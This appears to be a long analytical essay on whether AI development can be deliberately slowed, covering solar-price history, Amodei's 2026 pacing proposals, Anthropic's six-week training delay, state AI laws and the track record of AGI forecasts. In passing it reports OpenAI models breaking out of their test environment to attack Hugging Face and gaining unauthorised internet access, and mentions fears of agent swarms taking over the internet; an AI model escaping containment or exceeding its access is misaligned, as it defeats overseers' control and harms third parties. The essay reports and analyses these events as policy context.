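In 1956 one watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 it cost $0.82, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. The price follows a fairly straight line for decades on a logarithmic chart, which can make it look as if cheap solar power was coming whatever anyone did.

Yet, as Drago pointed out, governments subsidised solar power before it could compete. Its first practical use was in 1958 on the satellite Vanguard I, where almost any price was acceptable because a satellite can't be connected to the grid. Japan began subsidising panels on homes in 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new panels twenty years of payments at about 50 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour they fed into the grid, several times the wholesale price. Electricity customers paid for this through their bills. Manufacturers, increasingly in China and often with government support,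 built much larger factories to meet the demand.

World solar capacity grew from roughly 1 gigawatt in 2000 to about 100 in 2012, which is between six and seven doublings. If each doubling cuts the price by a fifth, that growth would lower it by a little over three quarters. If capacity had doubled only every five years without subsidies, the same growth would have taken 33 years, and the price would not have fallen as far until the 2030s.

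This calculation assumes, based on Wright's law, that making more panels causes their price to fall, but a lower price also causes people to buy more panels. Nagy and colleagues note that solar costs rose for a few years in the 2000s as materials became more expensive, largely because subsidised factories were competing for scarce silicon. But falling prices could not have produced the early German demand, since panels there still cost far more than their electricity was worth on the market. Governments bought panels in large numbers first, and most of the price fall came afterwards.

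Using data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as they did then. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling them for around $0.10 a watt, some at a loss. Nagy and colleagues did less well with a related forecast, projecting that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a likely range of 3 to 12 cents. In the United States it cost about 15 cents or more without subsidies, because the costs of roofers, permits and salespeople had not fallen the way panel prices had.

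The same policy does not work for every technology. Governments also paid for a great deal of nuclear power, and in the United States it became more expensive as companies built more of it. Solar panels are small and nearly identical, so factories make millions of them and can correct mistakes in the next batch, while a reactor takes years to build and often differs from the last one. Collingridge preferred many small units for a similar reason.

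Even when a technology follows a predictable curve, people can still have a lot of influence over how fast they move along it. In 2010 Germany, with little more than 1% of the world's population, installed about two fifths of the world's new solar capacity. If Germany had wanted to delay cheap solar power, it could have bought no panels, but it would also have needed Japan, Spain, Italy, California and eventually China to do the same.

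## Attempts to set the pace of AI

Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. That should make AI easier to slow down than cheap solar power, which almost any country could have hastened by buying panels. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his new AI company, xAI, within four months.

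Most of the 2023 signatories did not build frontier models, but by 2026 many of the people building them were asking for some way to slow down.

### What the builders asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They thought AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that these tools do not exist today, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, described what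 amounts to a prisoner's dilemma, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI and argues for slowing it, disagreed that the tools are missing. It thinks the US government could make American companies slow down now, with "essentially no further preparation". The two positions are compatible if the missing tools are mainly those for checking on other countries. The US government can inspect a company in San Francisco much more easily than one in Hangzhou.

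Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He said he changed his mind because AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and because OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

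He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise stop competitors from coordinating.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, that each side can verify.

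Anthropic committed itself to the first step, which does little to slow AI development but would make a later promise to slow down easier to believe. A White House accord has since encouraged other companies to make similar commitments. On the third step, the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

### Who agreed and who objected

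The heads of rival companies mostly agreed. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported Sam Altman's support on the day the essay came out, and Musk also responded favourably. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with an outline for legislation. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

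David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, considered all this a political ploy. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned over safety shortly before the September essay, and Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Sacks also called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The technology critic Dave Karpf has very different politics but also distrusts the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous and that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". But he points out that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

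A slowdown that froze the current ranking of AI companies would benefit whichever company was in front. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea. The leader's advantage also doesn't easily explain why the companies that were behind supported a slowdown.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thought Amodei had asked for far too little. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

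### Anthropic's six-week delay

The November essay also reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it did so after one of its models got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

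So companies can slow themselves down, but this may not slow AI much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week slowdown would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2–3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The model represents AI progress as a loop:

1. Researchers, AI assistants and computing power for experiments produce better training methods.
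2. Better methods and more computing power produce more capable models. The model combines the two in one quantity, called effective compute.
3. More capable models do more of the research, so the next improvement comes sooner.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain how they estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding completely. Their preferred method starts with how much AI already speeds up engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. They estimate how long that gain takes to double, then extend the trend until the gain is so large that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

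Anthropic's delay interrupts only part of this loop. Its researchers keep looking for better methods with the help of existing models, so the training run that starts in January should produce a better model than one started in November would have. The company mainly loses the extra help it would have had from the new model in the meantime.

A much simpler calculation than the AI Futures Project's gives a result of about the same size. Suppose the new model would make research 1 + s times as fast as it is now, and the company gets it L days late. The company loses Ls days of work at the old speed, which it can make up at the new speed in

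delay = Ls / (1 + s)

days. If the new model would make research 6% faster, getting it 42 days late costs about 2.4 days. If it would double the speed of research, the same wait costs 21 days. The cost of waiting therefore depends on how much better the next model is, and a delay costs little while each model is only slightly better than the last.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. These waits have more effect than their length suggests because they apply to every new model, including later ones that might greatly speed up research. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, and 60- to 90-day waits by about 3.5 to 5 months. In the simple formula,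 60-day waits for six generations of models that each make research 50% faster give a total delay of 120 days.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same AI Futures model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They got 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. They compare the delay from Amodei's proposed waiting period, about a third of a year, with his hope in September that slowing down might give "an extra year or two".

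These numbers are estimates, not measurements. Gould and Bostock's results come from the same model as Lifland's, so they are not an independent check, and nobody can yet compare the model's forecasts of automated research with what happens. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown, so it has some reason to find small measures inadequate. But the effect is small mainly because a company that delays one training run while its research continues has not stopped much of its work, and that is easy to see without the model.

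Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead, but the rest of the world would gain only a few days. Few companies will often give up that much of their lead for so small a gain to everyone else.

### What a joint pause would change

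If every company delayed pretraining for six weeks but continued its research, the effect would still be small, for the same reason. A joint pause would have to cover research too to have a much larger effect.

Even if a company stopped all work, it could delay frontier AI by no more than its lead over the next company. Suppose the leading American company would build some dangerous kind of AI in 12 months, the next American company in 15, and the best Chinese company in 21. The gaps between the American and Chinese companies roughly match Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The table shows what happens if different groups stop all work for two years and everyone else carries on as before.

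| Who stops for two years | When the first company gets there | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12 | None |
| The leading company | Month 15 | 3 months |
| All American companies | Month 21 | 9 months |
| All American and Chinese companies | Month 36 | 24 months |

Real rivals might slow down, because they could no longer copy the leader, or speed up by hiring its frustrated researchers. Even so, the table shows why Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

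Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research. People would keep the AI applications that are safe today. Verification is central to the plan because neither country trusts the other. Inspectors would probably find it easier to count chips in large data centres than to notice a few researchers testing an idea.

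An agreement also needs something to limit, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Companies would promise not to go below a certain score until people understood their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but that companies could cheat. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary English badly, so its score would make it look weaker than it was.

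Another approach requires companies to prove that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Nobody knows how to prove that a dangerously capable model is safe, so he expects auditors to give in to pressure and approve it. He and his colleagues would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research.

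In July the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They accept something close to the claim that the direction of technology is inevitable, but reject the claim that its pace is.

### What existing laws control

No law in force in the places that regulate AI most closely limits how fast companies may improve their models. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, describes the main American state laws for frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers Illinois's auditing rule. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains the European ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people.

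| Law | Main requirement | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Companies' conduct |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Companies' conduct |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 | Companies' conduct |
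| EU ban on "nudification" apps, from December 2026 | Do not offer AI for making such pictures or child sexual abuse material | Use |

Such laws could slow a company a little by giving its staff more to do or embarrassing it into caution. But New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The amendment that introduced the European ban also postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

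A bill introduced in California in December 2026 would control the pace of AI development directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, describe two limits in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that would start in April 2027. The largest developers could use only a fixed percentage of their computing power for frontier research. They would also have to wait a set time before using a new model to automate that research, though they could sell access to it or use it for safety work in the meantime. The bill shows that it is possible to write a law about pace, but it is still only a bill, and a state can't bind companies in China.

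Amodei's outline for a federal law would let the government block the training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, a position Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals got "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

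### Money and downloaded models

The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026. This includes data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they took in. AI is gaining momentum in Hughes's sense, since people are making investments in it that will be hard to abandon.

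Chips lose value quickly because better ones replace them. A chip with a useful life of five years loses about 2.3% of that life if it sits idle for six weeks, which comes to $2.3 billion for every $100 billion spent on chips. But a pause in research would not have to leave chips idle, because companies could use them to run existing models for paying customers, as the California bill would allow. Investors who had paid for much better models would still be disappointed, but they would not lose everything.

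Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run the models. The French company Mistral did this with a very large model in October 2026, and Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

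Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't recall them, just as the US government couldn't recall Zimmermann's encryption program. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. Publishing weights therefore makes access to existing models about as irreversible as anything in technology. But a downloaded model does not improve by itself, and training a much stronger one still takes a great deal of computing power. Governments could still limit the next generation, although a long pause at the frontier would give published models time to catch up.

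### The case against slowing

Amodei himself gives much of the case against slowing AI too much. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If advanced AI would prevent 10 million of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year, delaying it by a year would result in 10 million more deaths. That equals the average loss from a 1 in 820 chance of a disaster that kills all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. On these assumptions, a year's delay saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of such a disaster by more than about 0.12 percentage points.

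Many AI researchers think the danger is large enough that a delay would easily pass that test. But the delay has to reduce the danger, and a year without useful safety work may not do so. If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they may also advance unusually fast when it ends.

Another objection is that democracies would lose to China. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei claims. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and why factories, energy and alliances would matter so little. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, it is hard to see why the United States would still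 control its own AI.

Giving officials the power to block a training run is also dangerous, because a government could use it to punish a company it disliked or protect one it favoured. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risks is immature, but he still prefers them to letting companies judge themselves. This objection applies less to a simple limit on computing power than to a licence that depends on an official's opinion.

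### Can calling AI inevitable make it so?

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One theme she identified in the 15 hours of recordings was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI development to a gold rush.

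Leach argues that talk of AI being unstoppable kept senators from seriously considering laws to slow it. She also finds it contradictory that companies called AI unstoppable while warning that regulation might stifle it. The two claims are consistent if they mean that AI will advance somewhere in the world, but that American rules could drive it abroad.

Her evidence is limited to what people said, so it can't show what they would have done if they had believed otherwise. Blumenthal may simply have made an accurate forecast, since no pause happened. He also didn't think the government was helpless, because in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for developers of advanced AI. Congress did not pass it.

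Still, beliefs about what others will do can change what it makes sense to do oneself. They matter, for example, if the technology endangers whoever adopts it, so that adopting alone is worth 2.5 instead of the 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, adopting together 2 and restraint alone 1. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, the expected values are

restrain: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

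adopt: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

A company does better by holding back if the chance that its rivals will also hold back is above 2/3. If it puts that chance at 80%, it should hold back. If it has heard for years that nobody will hold back, and so puts the chance at 50%, it should race. Both sides can then end up racing because each expected the other to.

Public commitments might work in the opposite direction. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Anthropic's six-week delay may have a larger effect than the 2–3 days in Lifland's estimate if it persuades OpenAI, Google or the Chinese companies that a rival will give up part of its lead.

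## What forecasts of AI assume about human control

Anyone who forecasts AI must assume something about whether people will slow it down, even if they never mention it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) ask why experts who know much the same facts disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at many kinds of tasks. They argue that disputes about AI's future depend less on the technology than on people's beliefs about history and technological change.

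They divide the experts into two camps. Transformationalists expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics doubt that it can or will. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think the change is certain, while weak ones think it is likely. Bostrom, for example, wrote in 2009 that the change would come if current trends continued and superintelligence turned out to be feasible. Weak sceptics also make long-range predictions, but with different models. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think long-range predictions are meaningless or at least less useful than short-range ones. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead when estimating AI's effects.

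According to Fisher and Severini, three questions divide the camps:

1. Can anything non-biological be intelligent, and could we tell if it was?
2. How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
3. Will technological growth speed up, stay steady or stall?

They treat the third as a contest between innovations, which make later innovations easier, and new bottlenecks. Growth speeds up if the innovations outpace the bottlenecks and stalls if they don't.

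Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have argued for years about whether technological progress will level off. Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve but a steeper one always comes next, so progress as a whole is exponential. Modis thinks progress as a whole is an S-curve too. Past data can hardly settle this, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. On the standard S-curve, growth at 10% of the ceiling is only 10% slower than exponential growth, and nobody knows where the ceiling is. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of people, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. Extrapolating exponentials has gone wrong too. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal mining, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

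Fisher and Severini think science can't prove an answer to any of the three questions, which was more plausible when they wrote. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Philosophers can still argue about whether the systems understood any mathematics, but the proof is correct either way. Fisher and Severini also overstate what a transformationalist has to believe, because someone who expects AGI in 2028 needs current trends to last only two more years rather than forever.

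Fisher and Severini's three questions also leave out whether people could slow AI and whether they would choose to. Two weak transformationalists can give the same answers to all three questions and still disagree about this. Fisher and Severini do discuss control in their conclusion, where they write that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

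### What a date leaves out

*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis has narrowed his AGI forecast to two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026).

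Hassabis and Legg are forecasting slightly different things. Hassabis's standard for AGI is human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Almost no human could pass that test, so a system worth calling minimal AGI might arrive well before any system passes it.

Readers also can't tell from a date what would happen if people tried to slow AI. Google DeepMind has itself asked for strict limits on AI, so it matters whether "two to three years" assumes those limits.

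The AI Futures Project's researchers found this ambiguity in their own forecasts. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. In mid-2026 the project decided to make all its future forecasts conditional on AI advancing "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it.

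One milestone they forecast is the complete automation of coding, which they call the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. His simplest method takes three estimates. AI makes programmers about 2 times as fast today, the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every 5 months, and the milestone comes at about 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

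5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

The table shows how the answer changes with other estimates. The 1.2 is the top of the range in a study by the research group METR, which thought its figures were too low. The 3.5 months comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The last row shows a hypothetical slowdown that halves the rate of improvement.

| Speed-up today | Time for the gain to double | Time to reach 20 times |
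|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 21 months |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | 33 months |
| 2 times | 10 months | 42 months |

So in this model, the date depends more on whether a slowdown of that size happens than on who is right about how useful AI is to programmers now.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of the tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the numbers for all three methods, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. All three methods also assume no slowdown, so their agreement is no evidence about whether one will happen.

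In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and its effects to be transformative, but think that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly those effects arrive. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient, which would control how AI is used more than the direction it takes.

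But adoption can be slow without anyone controlling it. A hospital might take five years to reorganise itself around AI without anyone having chosen that pace. The argument also applies least to AI companies, which can start using a new model in their own research the day they finish training it. Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. The AI Futures Project thinks it probably would, and much of their disagreement is about whether the slow parts of society could hold back research inside a few companies.

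### Giving a slowdown its own probability

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an older forecast, was more explicit. It listed ten things that would all have to happen for AI to be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
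|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| People build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
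| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.4%. The "AI itself" row includes the possibility that a superintelligent but expensive AI would advise people to slow down. The two rows about deliberate slowing together imply a 37% chance (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) that people or AI would delay transformative AGI past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected pressure for regulation to rise massively as machines that could think and talk got cheaper, and calls to slow AI have grown along with its abilities.

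However, slowing accounts for little of their low total. Without those two rows it would be 0.6%, and the five technical rows alone give only 1.1%. They admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they avoided the two usual mistakes of overlooking other routes to the same result and forgetting that success at one step makes the next more likely. I doubt they fully avoided the second. AI that learned faster than people and cost less than $25 an hour to run would greatly help in designing robots and chip factories. If the robot and production rows were each 90%, the total would roughly triple, though only to 1.2%. The deadline is still 17 years away, so nobody can yet say how accurate the forecast is.

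A forecast can allow for a slowdown with only three numbers. Suppose the chance of AGI by some date is 65% without a deliberate slowdown and 35% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. These numbers are invented. The overall chance is

0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.455 + 0.105 = 0.56

or 56%. Someone who thinks AI is unstoppable sets the chance of a slowdown to zero. The last term then disappears, and the forecast becomes 65%. The error in the total is only nine percentage points, but the reader never sees the 35%. A government deciding whether to slow AI needs that number most, because the gap between 65% and 35% is what a slowdown could achieve.

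Publishing the forecast can change the chance of a slowdown, so a forecast that was right when it was made can become wrong once people read it. If governments are so frightened by the 56% forecast that a slowdown becomes 60% likely, the chance of AGI by that date falls to 47%. If readers conclude that the race is already lost and a slowdown becomes only 10% likely, the chance of AGI rises to 62%.

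That doesn't always make an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose people react predictably, so that the chance of a slowdown is always half of whatever chance of AGI the forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes p, a slowdown has a chance of p/2 and lowers the chance of AGI by 30 percentage points. The forecast stays correct after publication if

p = 0.65 − 0.30 × p/2

which gives p = 0.65/1.15, or about 56.5%. In practice nobody knows how people will react, and they may react to the headline more than to the number.

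The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by forecasting only the case without a slowdown, but this makes its forecasts harder to score. If governments intervene and AGI comes late, the forecast will not have been tested. Whoever scores it will also have to decide whether a delay as small as Anthropic's six weeks counts as a slowdown.

Conditional forecasts are easy to mistake for claims of inevitability. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that AI will kill everyone; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate AI; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms. The paper argues that all three present AI's path as predetermined. But it also reports that MIRI wants an "off switch" and international action to halt or strictly regulate AI, and that the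 Distributed AI Research Institute thinks people can reshape or reject it. MIRI is very confident about what would happen if someone built misaligned superintelligence, but that confidence is compatible with thinking that nobody has to build it.

### How the forecasts have scored

In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at short-range prediction, took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. The table gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to what AI later achieved.

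| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress. General progress in language models made all four results more likely, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large mistake about the speed of AI than to four separate ones.

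The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. AI and carbon removal may have differed because investors put a lot of money into AI while few people wanted to pay for carbon removal. If so, the forecasters partly misjudged what people would choose to fund.

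Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. As individuals, neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Accuracy was almost unrelated to how dangerous forecasters thought AI and other threats were. If someone turns out to be right about how fast AI advances, that is therefore little extra reason to trust their forecast of whether it will cause a disaster.

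Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and also found that most groups had underestimated its speed. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, but AI experts did too. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts, which some readers had dismissed as hype, were also too slow.

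The leaders look much worse in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), where only one of five settled predictions came true. The misses include Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. But five predictions is a very small sample, and the ledger collects the "loudest" ones. It also grades a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. Amodei's prediction looks more premature than foolish, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

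In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI automates coding and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found in February that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By the middle of that year, the estimate was 70–90%. The scenario had AI solving 85% of the problems on a popular coding test by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5%. Its figure for OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly too low, at $18 billion instead of about $20 billion.

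Its predictions about people and governments were less accurate. As far as the group could tell, China did not merge its AI projects in mid-2026 as predicted. The leading American company was supposed to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its lead was two months at most. The group's largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, though it suspects it chose a poor measure.

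Another scenario has been less accurate about revenue. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a scenario in which AI revenue reached around $100 billion a year by 2026. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* puts the most generous estimate at about $60 billion. It leaves open the predictions that AGI will arrive by 2027 and that the US government will set up a formal project to build it.

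Forecasters mostly predicted the direction of AI's capabilities correctly but misjudged the speed, with some expecting slower progress than occurred and others faster. The direction was easier to predict because people design benchmarks to measure things they want AI to do, so it is not very surprising when AI gets better at them.

Two recent benchmarks show how much can change in a year. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a professional.

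| Benchmark | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% in March 2026 | 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup; 100% for Astra on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% in October 2025 | 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort; about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |

The early scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Mowshowitz reported the later ARC scores, and Anthropic published the later freelance results in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

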